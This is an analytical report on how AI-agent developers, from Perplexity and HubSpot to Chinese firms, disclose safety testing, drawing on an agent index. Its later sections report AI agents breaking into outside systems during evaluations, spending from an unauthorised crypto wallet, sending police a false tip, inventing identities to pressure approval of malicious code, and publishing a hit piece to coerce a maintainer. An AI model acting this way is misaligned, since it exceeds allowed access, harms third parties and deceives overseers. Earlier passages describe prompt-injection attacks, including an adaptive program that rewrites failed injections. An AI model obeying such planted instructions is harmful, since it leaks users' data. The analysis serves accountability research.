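Perplexity's researchers published a paper on prompt injection, *BrowseSafe*, in November 2025. It came with 14,719 web pages for testing whether a model can spot hidden instructions. The index lists BrowseSafe among Comet's safeguards, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet itself.

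In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger follow-up, *BrowseSafe++*. They started with pages that "a deployed browser agent", presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these as possible attacks, and the team added a sample of pages that matched simple text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three AI models judge every page twice. They kept a page if at least four of the six judgments were that it contained an instruction meant to divert the agent from its task.

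Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of them, at least about 89% of its flags were apparently false alarms, assuming the three models judged well. The collection can't show how many attacks the classifier missed, because it excludes pages that triggered neither check. It does show that prompt injection happens on ordinary websites, not only in researchers' demonstrations.

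The team then trained a small detector on these pages. Based on its published scores, it caught about 92% to 98% of the attacked pages, depending on the format in which it read them, and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of the clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this task, wrongly flagged 14% to 15%. The detector had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection, but it also takes little enough compute to run on every page a user visits.

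Chen and colleagues also built a program that rewrites a failed injection based on the agent's response and tries again. The original injections worked on only a few percent of tasks, but the rewritten ones worked 79% of the time on average across the agents tested. They also found that some models could recognize an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task. They conclude that a detection score alone doesn't show how well an agent resists attacks.

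By that standard, neither Perplexity's detector scores nor the 79% shows how often a malicious page could get Comet to forward a user's email. The team ran general models as agents in a sandbox, so Comet with all its protections could do much better. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Agent Security Risks* mentions a test in which outsiders got some disguised instructions past Comet's detector, but Adversa is a security company and was repeating someone else's result.

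Perplexity's researchers already have the pages, the tasks, the attack goals and a program that checks whether an attack succeeded. Running the same attacks against Comet with its protections switched on would give them a better measure than OpenAI published for ChatGPT Agent, whose test figures left out most of the product's protections. They have the expertise to do this, but they may worry about the headline a bad result would produce.

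### Manus and Browser Use

Manus had much less safety information. The startup Butterfly Effect introduced it on 6 March 2025 and, according to Wong, in *Assessing Manus*, marketed it as a general agent that acts autonomously. Staufer and colleagues found information in only one of its eight safety fields, which tied it with an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for last place. (They list Manus as a Cayman Islands company, so it isn't in their Chinese group.)

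Manus is also on the team's list of eight agents with a known incident or reported weakness. If both that list and Manus's total of one filled field are right, the filled field is the one for incidents, and the annotators found nothing about guardrails, sandboxing, tests or a bug bounty. But the May 2026 revision added three agents to the incident list, and the team may not have updated Manus's total. In that case Manus would have two filled fields, including the one for incidents.

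Staufer and colleagues rate the open-source agent Browser Use at autonomy levels L4 to L5, the same as Comet. They found no way for the user to step in during a task. The agent's developer advertises that it can get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human".

Browser Use's code is open, so outsiders could check how the agent handles untrusted pages. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (May 2025) examined the files that assemble the text the agent sends to its model. It found no instruction warning the model about malicious pages, and nothing marking where the developer's instructions ended and a page's content began. The software also put the page's content at the end of the text, where language models tend to give words more weight, which would help an attacker. The developer may have changed the code since the paper was published.

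Open code makes this kind of outside check possible, but few of the open agents in the 2024 index seem to have received one. The 2025 index either missed this check or didn't count it, since Browser Use isn't among the eight agents listed with known incidents or weaknesses. The annotators read documentation rather than code, so an agent with an empty incident field may still have well-documented flaws.

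Outsiders can learn the least about Manus because its code is closed and its developer had published almost nothing about safety. Browser Use was poorly defended in 2025, but a company considering installing it could find that out and add its own protections.

### HubSpot's Breeze

HubSpot sells marketing, sales and customer support software built around a database of a business's customers, and its Breeze agents work with that database. To set up an agent, the business fills in a prompt template, chooses which tools the agent may use, and decides which actions need approval.

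At this stage, the agent's autonomy is L1 to L3, because a person makes the decisions. Approval is on by default. The customer can then change the settings so that an event, such as a new database entry, starts the agent. An agent started this way can run in the background without asking anyone, which puts it at L5, the top of the scale.

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists 14 ready-made agents and gives no test results for any of them. Every agent has the same three labels, which name the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and two lists of security concerns from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. This includes both the Blog Research Agent, which suggests topics for articles, and the Prospecting Agent, which contacts potential customers. On HubSpot's *Content Generation* page, the controls behind such labels include promises that the model provider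 won't keep customers' data or train models on it. These promises are valuable, but they don't show how well an agent does its job.

HubSpot paid a company named PacketLabs to run a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues note the test but found no method or results. According to HubSpot's *Trust Center*, the 2025 test covered HubSpot's web application "including the LLMs that power HubSpot's AI features", and the report on it describes the methods, main findings and repairs. The report is presumably among the documents on the site that HubSpot restricts to customers and people who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

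The index was right to record no public results, but a company buying Breeze can probably read more than the index contains. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports second-hand that the testers found low overall risk, with prompt injection not fully fixed. Adversa's page gives Breeze's overall score as both 4.01 and 2.93, so its account needs checking against the testers' report. If it is accurate, it is more useful to a buyer than the three labels.

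A decent reason to keep such a report private is that details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But people who aren't HubSpot customers also deal with Breeze agents, for example when they ask a question in a company's support chat or get a sales email. They have no obvious reason to sign an agreement with HubSpot, and a researcher who signed one probably couldn't publish the report's contents.

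### What compliance audits examine

HubSpot's announcements for 2026 include its first SOC 1 report, which covers controls that affect financial reporting, new SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, and a statement on HIPAA, the US health data law. Perplexity claims compliance with SOC 2, GDPR (the European data protection law) and PCI (the payment card industry's security standard). The audits that business vendors most often cite examine how a company is run.

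| Audit | What the auditor examines | Example for an agent that updates customer records |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the company's controls over data are well designed on a given date | The company has rules on who may change the agent's access |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether those controls worked over a period of time | Staff followed the rules throughout the period |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security | Somebody is responsible for the risk that an outsider steals the records |
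| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a similar system for managing its use of AI | The company has assessed what the agent could do wrong and reviews that assessment |

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants developed SOC 2. Bluleadz, a firm that helps companies use HubSpot, passed a Type I audit of its controls as of 27 January 2026. Bluleadz (2026) announced in June that it had also passed a Type II audit, which covers a longer period. HubSpot's own Type II report covers security, availability and confidentiality. A SOC 3 report is a short summary for readers who don't need the full report.

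None of these audits measures an agent's behavior, and an agent can do harm while every control works as designed. Suppose a Breeze agent reads a support message with a hidden instruction to email a list of customers to an outside address. An auditor would have checked that only authorized accounts can read the list and that the system logs every access. The agent's account is authorized, and the system would log its access. If the agent obeyed the instruction, the list could leak and the company could still pass its next audit.

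ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering this because it is specifically about AI. A company might well test its agents to satisfy the auditor, but the auditor certifies how the company manages AI, and the certificate doesn't show how often an agent failed. One certificate can also cover several products. Salesforce's *Marketing Cloud* page lists a single ISO 42001 certificate for the company's AI platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI features in Slack. A buyer can conclude that Salesforce has a process for managing AI risks, but not that any particular Agentforce agent is hard to fool.

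### Safeguards left to the customer

Many business platforms also leave the choice of safeguards to the people who build agents on them. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's Agent Builder, for example, offer optional guardrails.

A small firm might use such a platform to handle its email. Each new message starts the agent, which has access to the firm's customer records and can send replies. The platform may offer a filter that checks incoming messages for hidden instructions and a setting that holds each reply until a person approves it. The firm has to know these exist, understand why they matter, and accept the extra cost or delay. If it doesn't use them, it needs to know how safely the agent works without them, but the vendor has published little that would help.

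Seven of the 13 business agents in the 2025 index have documented guardrail options but no documented sandboxing. On some platforms, customers can stop a misbehaving agent only by stopping all their agents or withdrawing the whole deployment. Business platforms also generally leave it to customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. HubSpot does better, since its support agent's chat carries a "Powered by AI" label, according to Adversa.

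This arrangement is reasonable for decisions that only the customer can make, such as which employees should approve refunds. It is harder to justify for the defenses themselves. A firm with ten employees is much less able than Salesforce to judge whether a filter catches most prompt injections, and Salesforce could measure this once for all its customers.

Vendors' AI documents tend to cover only parts of an agent. Salesforce's *Model Card* for HyperClassifier describes one of the models used in Agentforce. For its Build Agent, which writes code, ServiceNow refers readers to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the underlying model but not what ServiceNow built around it. Okta, which sells login software and isn't in the index, is a partial exception. Its 2026 *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* covers a specific product, a group of agents that help administrators,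 and Okta wrote it while the product was still in beta. Okta's cards cover intended uses, limitations and evaluation, though the company warns that they aren't technical reports.

### The case for the vendors

Business software vendors can argue that their agents are less dangerous to begin with. Breeze agents can't run code or open files on the customer's computers, so they can't wipe a disk as a malfunctioning coding agent could. Their tools that change data ask for approval by default. Staufer and colleagues call the restriction to internal databases and company tools "a natural sandbox".

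However, the sandbox still lets agents exchange data with the outside. According to Adversa, Breeze agents can browse the web, connect to outside services such as Notion, and answer strangers in a support chat, and the Prospecting Agent can send emails on its own once an administrator has set it up. An attacker could steal private records through an agent that can read them, receive messages from strangers and send data out. Three of the eight agents with known incidents or weaknesses in the 2025 index are business agents, from Google, Microsoft and ServiceNow. The restrictions prevent some kinds of harm, but they don't rule out leaks of customer records, which are probably what HubSpot's customers worry about most.

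The vendors are also giving customers what they ask for. HubSpot says its Trust Center has "everything you need to complete your security review", and a corporate buyer's review usually includes questions about SOC 2. The audits also address real dangers. In August 2025, attackers stole the digital keys that connected Drift, another company's AI chatbot, to other business software, and HubSpot found that the attackers had used the keys to reach some of its customers' data. Because an attacker with the right key doesn't need to trick a model, sound rules about who holds keys and how quickly the company can cancel them may prevent as many losses as a better defense against prompt injection.

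Buyer demand is a weak reason for vendors to offer only security certificates. Buyers ask for SOC 2 partly because it exists and every vendor knows what it means, and no equally familiar document describes how an agent behaves. If a vendor published an account of how its agent behaves, buyers could ask its competitors for the same.

Vendors can also say that an agent's safety depends on how each customer sets it up. This is largely true of a platform such as Zapier's, where customers design agents from scratch, but less convincing for HubSpot, whose 14 agents come ready-made and whose customers mostly fill in templates.

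G2, a marketplace for business software, tested HubSpot's support agent on a standard set of 50 tasks. Its *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* page reports that the agent passed 18.5 of them on average and scored 83% for accuracy and 69% for "policy compliance", which presumably measures whether its answers followed the rules it had been given. That average may be too low because tasks with no result score zero, as failed tasks do. G2 makes money from software vendors and buyers, and these are not safety tests. Still, G2 was able to run them without knowing how any particular customer had set up the agent, and HubSpot, which knows the product far better, could run similar tests that include malicious messages.

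## What did Chinese developers report?

Chinese developers published a lot about what their agents can do but almost nothing about safety. The 2025 index includes five agents from companies incorporated in China: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's TARS, MiniMax Agent, Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer and Z.ai's AutoGLM. On average, their entries are even emptier than those of the business software vendors. The implications for safety are less clear, partly because companies in China file some assessments with the government that the public can't read.

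### Five agents and their safety fields

AutoGLM operates websites and phone apps through the screen, much as a person would. Kimi OK Computer and MiniMax Agent are chat products that can build a website, make slides or do research over many steps. Mobile-Agent is an open-source project for operating phones and PCs, which Alibaba also advertises for televisions and in-vehicle systems. The table summarizes the AI Agent Index's entries for these four agents.

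| Agent | Autonomy | Safety fields filled | What fills them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM (Z.ai) | L4 | 1 of 8 | Benchmark scores |
| Kimi OK Computer (Moonshot AI) | L3 | 1 of 8 | Demonstrations, without scores |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax) | L3 | 2 of 8 | Benchmark scores; a note that tasks run on MiniMax's servers |
| Mobile-Agent (Alibaba) | L4 to L5 | 2 of 8 | Benchmark scores; commands that open and close a sandbox |

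The annotators filled 6 of 32 fields for these four agents. Four of the six entries are in the benchmark field, which covers ability. Without that field, the annotators filled 2 of 28 fields, compared with nearly half for the other 26 agents in the index. One of the two, on MiniMax's servers, is barely a disclosure, since the annotators also noted that the company doesn't disclose how it isolates tasks.

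Staufer and colleagues name only Moonshot AI and Manus as having a single filled field, but by a literal count Z.ai also has only one. Two of the empty fields for Z.ai's AutoGLM have an explanation after "None found", so a count of exact matches would have missed them. That might also explain why the paper's chart falls two short of its stated total, though this is a guess.

But the annotators may have been too strict with Z.ai. They marked AutoGLM's sandboxing as "None found", but the same entry says it works on "sandboxed cloud computers". They also found that it needs the user's input for logins, payments and publishing a blog post, and they credited Claude Code under guardrails for similar confirmations. If both were counted, AutoGLM would still have only three filled fields.

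It isn't clear which product ByteDance's entry covers. Staufer and colleagues call the agent "Agent TARS" in their paper, but the index's website lists "UI-TARS-desktop". These are separate apps that don't work together, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance launches Agent TARS, an open source AI automation agent*. Agent TARS automates a browser, while UI-TARS-desktop operates the whole computer with its own model, so a safety test of one would provide little information about the other. ByteDance did warn that Agent TARS was a technical preview and advised against using it in production.

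The ByteDance agent, under either name, is not among the four with an agent-specific system card or the three with documented outside testing. Staufer and colleagues also found no safety framework or compliance standard for it.

### Scores for phones and computers

Three of the four developers in the table reported benchmark results in some detail. Alibaba reported scores on seven tests of operating a screen, including OSWorld (desktop tasks) and Android World (phone tasks). Z.ai reported four such tests for AutoGLM and five general ones for its underlying model. MiniMax reported eight tests, covering coding, tool use and web search.

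Some of these results come from research papers on training agents to use computers. The annotators read three Z.ai papers, ComputerRL, MobileRL and the AutoGLM technical report, and found no mention of risk evaluations. This omission matters more than an empty field on a product page because researchers who train an agent on phone tasks already have simulated phones, a set of tasks and a program that checks the result. They could add tasks in which a careless agent pays the wrong person or deletes a contact, and report how often that happened.

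The companies also promoted their scores. According to DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’*, Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu AI, claimed "state-of-the-art" results on benchmarks such as AgentBench when it launched a version named AutoGLM-Rumination.

Mobile-Agent is the most worrying of the four on paper. The annotators put it near the top of the autonomy scale, found no rule about when it needs approval, and saw no button for stopping it in Alibaba's demonstration video. The published sandbox commands help developers who use Alibaba's cloud service, but they don't show how the agent behaves on somebody's own phone. The project is open source, though, and doesn't seem to have a finished consumer interface yet, so outsiders can at least inspect it before they rely on it.

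### Is the difference from other developers real?

The University of Cambridge reported that only one of the five Chinese agents had "any safety frameworks or compliance standards of any kind". That agent is AutoGLM. The evidence for a gap is much weaker for safety frameworks than for compliance standards.

Fifteen of the 30 agents in the index refer to a safety framework. If AutoGLM is one of them, 1 of the 5 Chinese agents does so, compared with 14 of the 25 others. Five agents picked at random would include at most one that refers to a framework about 16% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so chance could easily produce the difference.

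The result also depends on how to classify two entries. For Z.ai, the annotators list a "Self-Discipline Principles Statement" and a page on content safety, both for its developer platform. Judging by their titles, these have little in common with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. For Alibaba, they list an AI governance research center, which is an organization, not a policy, and the paper doesn't count it.

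| What counts | Chinese agents | Other agents | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, including Z.ai's documents | 1 of 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.16 |
| Framework, if Z.ai's documents were not among the 15 | 0 of 5 | 15 of 25 | 0.02 |
| Framework, with Alibaba's research center added | 2 of 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.43 |
| Compliance standard | 1 of 5 | 24 of 25 | 0.001 |

Reclassifying a single company moves the probability from 0.16 to 0.02 or 0.43, so these data don't show whether Chinese developers are less likely to have a framework. Most of the apparent gap probably comes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If all ten of their agents are among the 15 with a framework, only 4 of the 15 agents from other non-Chinese developers, such as HubSpot and Perplexity, have one. That is 27%, close to the 20% for agents from Z.ai and other Chinese developers.

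The evidence for a gap in compliance standards is much stronger. Only five agents in the index have no standard on record, and four of them are among its five Chinese agents. Product type doesn't explain the gap either. None of the Chinese agents is a business product, the kind whose vendors are most likely to collect certificates, but at least 11 of the other 12 chat and browser agents have a standard on record. It is unclear whether the annotators counted the same thing in both countries.

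### What Z.ai filed with the state

For Z.ai, the annotators recorded two registered algorithms and one registered model as compliance, rather than a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. The registrations fall under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires companies that offer services to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators publish lists of registered services, but not the assessments.

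This skews the comparison in the last row of the table. Moonshot sells Kimi subscriptions in yuan, and a public chatbot in China generally needs the same registration, so Moonshot is probably registered too, though the annotators didn't record it. The same is likely true of the other large Chinese developers. Counting registration for every developer could close the gap in compliance standards, while excluding it because it is a legal duty and not a voluntary audit would leave none of the five Chinese agents with a compliance standard.

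The registration could explain why some safety work isn't public. A company that has sent its assessment to a regulator has less reason to write another for the public, and the filing process doesn't require it to publish the first. However, the filing is a poor substitute for a report on an agent. Z.ai's model registration is for its chatbot, ChatGLM, and the registration number appears to end in a date, 22 August 2023, more than a year before AutoGLM first came out in October 2024. The Measures also deal mainly with content, such as material that threatens state security or discriminates against people. Even if Z.ai published the whole assessment, it would probably resemble a system card for an underlying model and wouldn't cover AutoGLM's errors as an agent, such as pressing the wrong button.

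A newer Chinese rule has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Outsiders can check these labels, unlike the assessment. Z.ai claims to comply, and the annotators saw an "AI-generated" mark in the corner of images that AutoGLM made. They found no information about how AutoGLM identifies itself to people other than its user.

### Testing without names, and a pledge

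Outside organizations have tested some Chinese models, but mostly in ways that are of little use to buyers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models in July 2025: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a ChinAI newsletter issue with a translation of the institute's report, CAICT rated one model "controllable" risk, three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two presumably did worse.

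ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymized, so someone choosing between Qwen and GLM can't tell which carried the higher risk. The tests were also of models, so even with names attached they wouldn't fill the index's field for outside testing of an agent. Still, they are fairly good evidence that others can have done real testing even where a Chinese developer's entry is empty.

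CAICT also publicized the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that 17 companies signed in 2024. Their promises included testing their models with red teams and being more open about them. The pledge is similar to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, and when choosing agents, Staufer and colleagues counted a developer as "significant" if it had signed either one. They don't list the Chinese pledge as a safety framework in the entries for Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai, which seems right because a shared pledge is not a company's own policy.

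The US government's CAISI also tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's newly released Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Kimi OK Computer ran on Kimi K2, a related but different model, so the index had reason to leave the agent's outside testing field empty.

### Did the annotators miss documents in Mandarin?

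Language looks like a weak explanation for the missing safety information. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the index's coverage of safety frameworks, including any that companies had published only in Mandarin. The entries for these agents also cite Chinese pages throughout, some of them in machine translation. MiniMax Agent is plainly meant for customers abroad as well, since its subscriptions are priced in dollars, at $19 and $69 a month, but its safety entries are nearly as empty as the others.

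The native speakers reviewed frameworks, however, and Staufer and colleagues don't describe an equally careful second check of fields such as guardrails or bug bounties. They could have missed a Chinese-language security page on Alibaba's cloud site. The AI Agent Index warns that the compliance of Chinese companies "may simply not be publicly documented".

The remaining possibility is that these companies did less safety work on their agents, or did it and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which. The research papers without any risk evaluation are some evidence of less work, at least at Z.ai, because its researchers were already writing about what their agents could do. The filing rules are some evidence that the companies did safety work on the models and kept it private. But there is no sign of a hidden report on the agents themselves, and the different certificates and the language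 barrier can't account for 26 empty fields out of 32.

### Where Manus belongs

Manus is not in the Chinese group with Kimi because the index sorts developers by place of incorporation and lists Manus as a Cayman Islands company. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) reported that some people saw the move as a way to soften the effect of US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology. The World Economic Forum's *Manus AI* page describes the company as based in Singapore.

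Annotators can look up where a company is incorporated, but the answer depends on which company in a group they pick. Alibaba's entry names its operating company in Hangzhou, so Mobile-Agent counts as Chinese. The listed parent, Alibaba Group, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, as the index says Manus is. A stricter rule that used the top company in each group would not have counted Alibaba as Chinese.

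Adding Manus to this group would hardly change the picture of safety reporting. Manus has only one safety field filled, so the five agents with known totals would have 33 of 40 fields empty, or about 83%, compared with 81% for the four without it. The change would make more difference to the figures for chat agents. The index finds 44% of their safety fields empty, compared with 66% for business agents, but that average combines two groups with very different rates. Manus, AutoGLM, Kimi OK Computer and MiniMax Agent account for about 27 of the 42 empty fields. The other eight chat agents, seven of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have only about a quarter of their fields empty.

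### From 2024 to 2026

The 2024 index is of little use for comparison because it included so few systems from outside the West. One of the Chinese systems it covered was AutoWebGLM, a web-browsing agent from Tsinghua University and its partners. According to the AI Agent Index's *AutoWebGLM* card, the agent ran on the ChatGLM3-6B model, and the index team found no safety policy for it.

That model belongs to the same family as AutoGLM, so the two entries roughly show how one line of research changed over time. By the end of 2025, Z.ai had documents that the annotators could list under safety frameworks, but it still had no published safety test of the agent. AutoWebGLM was partly a university project, so the change in policy documents may only reflect a company taking over from academics.

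In 2026, the companies and their observers have said more about safety, but mostly about models. Autumn headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on cyberattacks in Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. The staged release suggests that Z.ai saw some risk in making the model available to everyone at once. All three are real steps, but none is in itself a published test of an agent.

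Concordia AI also runs its own evaluations of frontier models. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Concordia has an interest in the subject, and its staff helped write the 2025 index, but it doesn't sell the models it tests.

Outsiders can do this kind of work partly because Chinese developers often release their models openly. Moonshot and MiniMax had both released the models behind their 2025 agents, but kept the agents closed. As the HarnessRisk results showed, models from Z.ai and MiniMax can do well in outside safety tests even if their developers report little.

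MiniMax has published more about how it builds its agent. In a January post on what it had learned in 2025, MiniMax (2026) advised developers to "tinker first" and choose an architecture later, because new models arrive faster than any fixed system can adapt to them. This is sensible engineering advice, but if MiniMax rebuilds the scaffolding whenever a better model comes out, a safety test of last year's agent will soon be out of date. The company would need to repeat the test with each major release, much as OpenAI has done for Codex.

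## What can be concluded from a missing safety report?

An empty safety field doesn't by itself establish that the developer never tested its agent, that the agent is riskier than others, or that the developer is hiding bad results. Many small vendors probably did little testing, but there is much less evidence that agents without reports are more dangerous or that their developers are hiding something.

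### Did the developer test the agent?

Both index teams warn that companies may have internal safety documents that the teams couldn't find. Some do exist, including HubSpot's penetration test report and the security assessments that Chinese developers file with regulators.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) illustrates how much testing the public doesn't see. In July 2026, the company searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that its models had reached the internet. A system card summarizes runs like these in a few percentages.

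How strongly a missing safety report suggests that a developer did no testing depends on what share of the developers that test also publish. Suppose that half of 100 developers test their agents and a fifth of those publish the results. Of the 90 that published nothing, 40 (44%) ran tests. The estimate before looking for a report would have been 50%, so not finding one hardly changes it. If nine in ten of the developers that test also publish, only five of the 55 that published nothing (9%) ran tests.

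These numbers are invented, but real developers differ in the same way. OpenAI often publishes its agent tests, so a missing report from OpenAI is some evidence that it didn't run the test, though not proof, since it tested its Atlas browser without writing a system card. Business software vendors almost never publish test results, so a missing report from one of them is weak evidence about whether it ran tests privately.

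A search of public documents can't show that a company ran no private tests, which is why Leon Staufer's team defined "None found" so cautiously. Staufer went further than the team's data when Free Malaysia Today quoted him as saying that evaluations need to fit the context in which people use an agent, that this is "very hard to do", and that only the very big AI companies currently do it. He has read far more developer documentation than most people and may well be right about most startups.

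### What the index's checks could catch

The 2025 team checked its entries with some care, but mostly against the same public sources. Staufer and colleagues assigned a second author to each entry, who disagreed with the first on only 37 of them, or 2.7%. Many fields, such as the developer's name, were easy to agree on. Still, even if all 37 disagreements had been among the 240 safety entries, the two authors would have agreed on about 85% of those. This suggests that the team read its sources consistently, but it can't show that the team found every source, because both authors could have missed the same page.

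The team's check with GPT-5.2, which searched for official pages and proposed a new version of each entry, was a good way to find safety pages that people had overlooked. However, the model's instructions included the existing entry, which may have made it too likely to repeat an answer of "None found". The team also told it to leave out general company information unless it was relevant, so it may have omitted a company-wide security test that covered the agent.

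Only the developers could have told the team about unpublished work, and few of them replied. The response rate fell from 36% for the 2024 index to 23% for the 2025 index. The 23% could mean either five of the 22 developers or seven of the 30 agents. Developers had four weeks to answer, part of which fell during the holidays.

If the draft missed a published test, the developer could have corrected it by sending a link. A developer's silence is therefore mild evidence that it had published no test, assuming the email reached someone who would have known. Silence is much weaker evidence about private tests, because a company with unpublished results would have had to release them or ask the team to take its word, and it had little to gain from either for an index of public information.

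### Is the agent riskier?

A missing safety report may mean that an agent was never tested, and an untested agent is more likely to have flaws that its developer could have found and fixed. OpenAI, for example, says it fixed the vulnerabilities behind the attacks that the UK AI Security Institute found against ChatGPT Agent. But the 2025 index can't distinguish untested agents from those whose tests weren't published, and only one of its fields, on known incidents, concerns harm that has already happened.

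Eight of the 30 agents have an incident or a reported weakness on record: ChatGPT, Claude Code, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Perplexity's Comet, Opera's Neon browser, Manus and ServiceNow's agents. The first version of the paper listed five and left out Claude Code, even though the paper's sample entry recorded the espionage campaign.

The incident list does not support the idea that agents with missing safety reports have more incidents. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are better documented than the rest, but three of their ten are on the list (30%), compared with five of the other 20 (25%). None of the five Chinese agents is on it, although their safety entries are among the emptiest in the index. These numbers are too small to show that well-documented agents are riskier or that Chinese agents are safer.

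A more likely explanation is that incidents become known where people look for them. Security researchers have more reason to examine ChatGPT than an agent few people use, and findings about it get more attention. The list also mixes misuse with vulnerabilities. Claude Code is on it because criminals or spies misused it, whereas Comet and Neon are there because outsiders found that malicious web pages could give them instructions. A weakness that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it may do no harm, and the developer may fix it within days.

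Whether an incident becomes public also depends partly on chance. In February 2026, the software developer Scott Shambaugh wrote that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to make him accept its changes to an open-source project, according to Free Malaysia Today. People heard about it because Shambaugh wrote about it publicly. The agent's supposed owner stayed anonymous and claimed to have given it only general instructions. If an agent at a small company sends a customer the wrong invoice, the company may correct it without telling anyone, in which case the index will list no incident.

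### Incidents at the companies that publish the most

In 2026, agents from some of the companies with the fullest safety reports accessed outside systems without permission. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and had done it during an evaluation, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

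OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also reached a customer of another company and, on 19 July, parts of OpenAI's internal systems.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

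OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 and 24 July, it found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest break-ins were in April. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic told its testing partner and the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed the break-ins.

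Within days, Meta also reported that one of its models had exploited another company's security flaw during an evaluation, according to *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 6 August 2026).

OpenAI's public list of incidents had grown to 19 by October, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată în criptomonede*, a Romanian news report based partly on Fortune's coverage. OpenAI discovered three of the four newest incidents only in August or September. In one, a model paid for something it needed from a cryptocurrency wallet it wasn't authorized to use.

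Anthropic disclosed two more cases in October, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. In the other, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model invented identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code.

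| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July | 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Hugging Face caught the intrusion |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI model spends money from someone else's wallet | 26 June | October | OpenAI found it in September |
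| Anthropic model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic disclosed it in a report |

Apart from the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim disclosed, these incidents took about three to four months to become public. Most of the delay in disclosing the Anthropic intrusions came before anyone at the company had looked for them, and Anthropic published within a week of finding them. OpenAI was also slow to disclose the June payment partly because it found the payment late.

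These incidents are weak evidence about products that people use. Anthropic's three intrusions happened in tests where it had switched off its misuse monitoring, and the company says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked them. The intrusions involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that runs that many hacking exercises has more chances for something to go wrong than one that runs none, and it also has records to search afterward.

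For the same reason, a clean record at a company that tests less is not very reassuring. If two organizations didn't notice a break-in by Anthropic's models, others could have missed one by another developer's models. Outsiders who do notice may not know whose models were involved. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Their behavior resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company. An attempt that can't be confidently traced to a developer would not appear in any developer's index entry.

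The Anthropic case also shows that outside testing can go wrong. The intrusions happened during evaluations with Irregular, the security company that the 2025 index lists as the outside tester of OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic says that both companies missed the open internet connection and could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly. This doesn't make outside testing a bad idea, but a completed testing field in an index can't show whether the test was well run.

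### Is it safety-washing?

Staufer and colleagues describe companies' selective disclosure of safety evidence as a weaker form of "safety washing". This is a milder accusation than lying about safety, but it still implies that a company has results, or could easily get them, and chooses what to publish with its image in mind.

The index shows lopsided reporting, since many agents have no published safety results even though their developers have a safety framework, but the counts don't show why. They also don't show that most companies prefer to publish flattering scores. Only nine agents have coding or computer-use scores and five have internal safety results, so at least 16 of the 30 have neither. The developers of those agents seem reluctant to publish any measurements at all.

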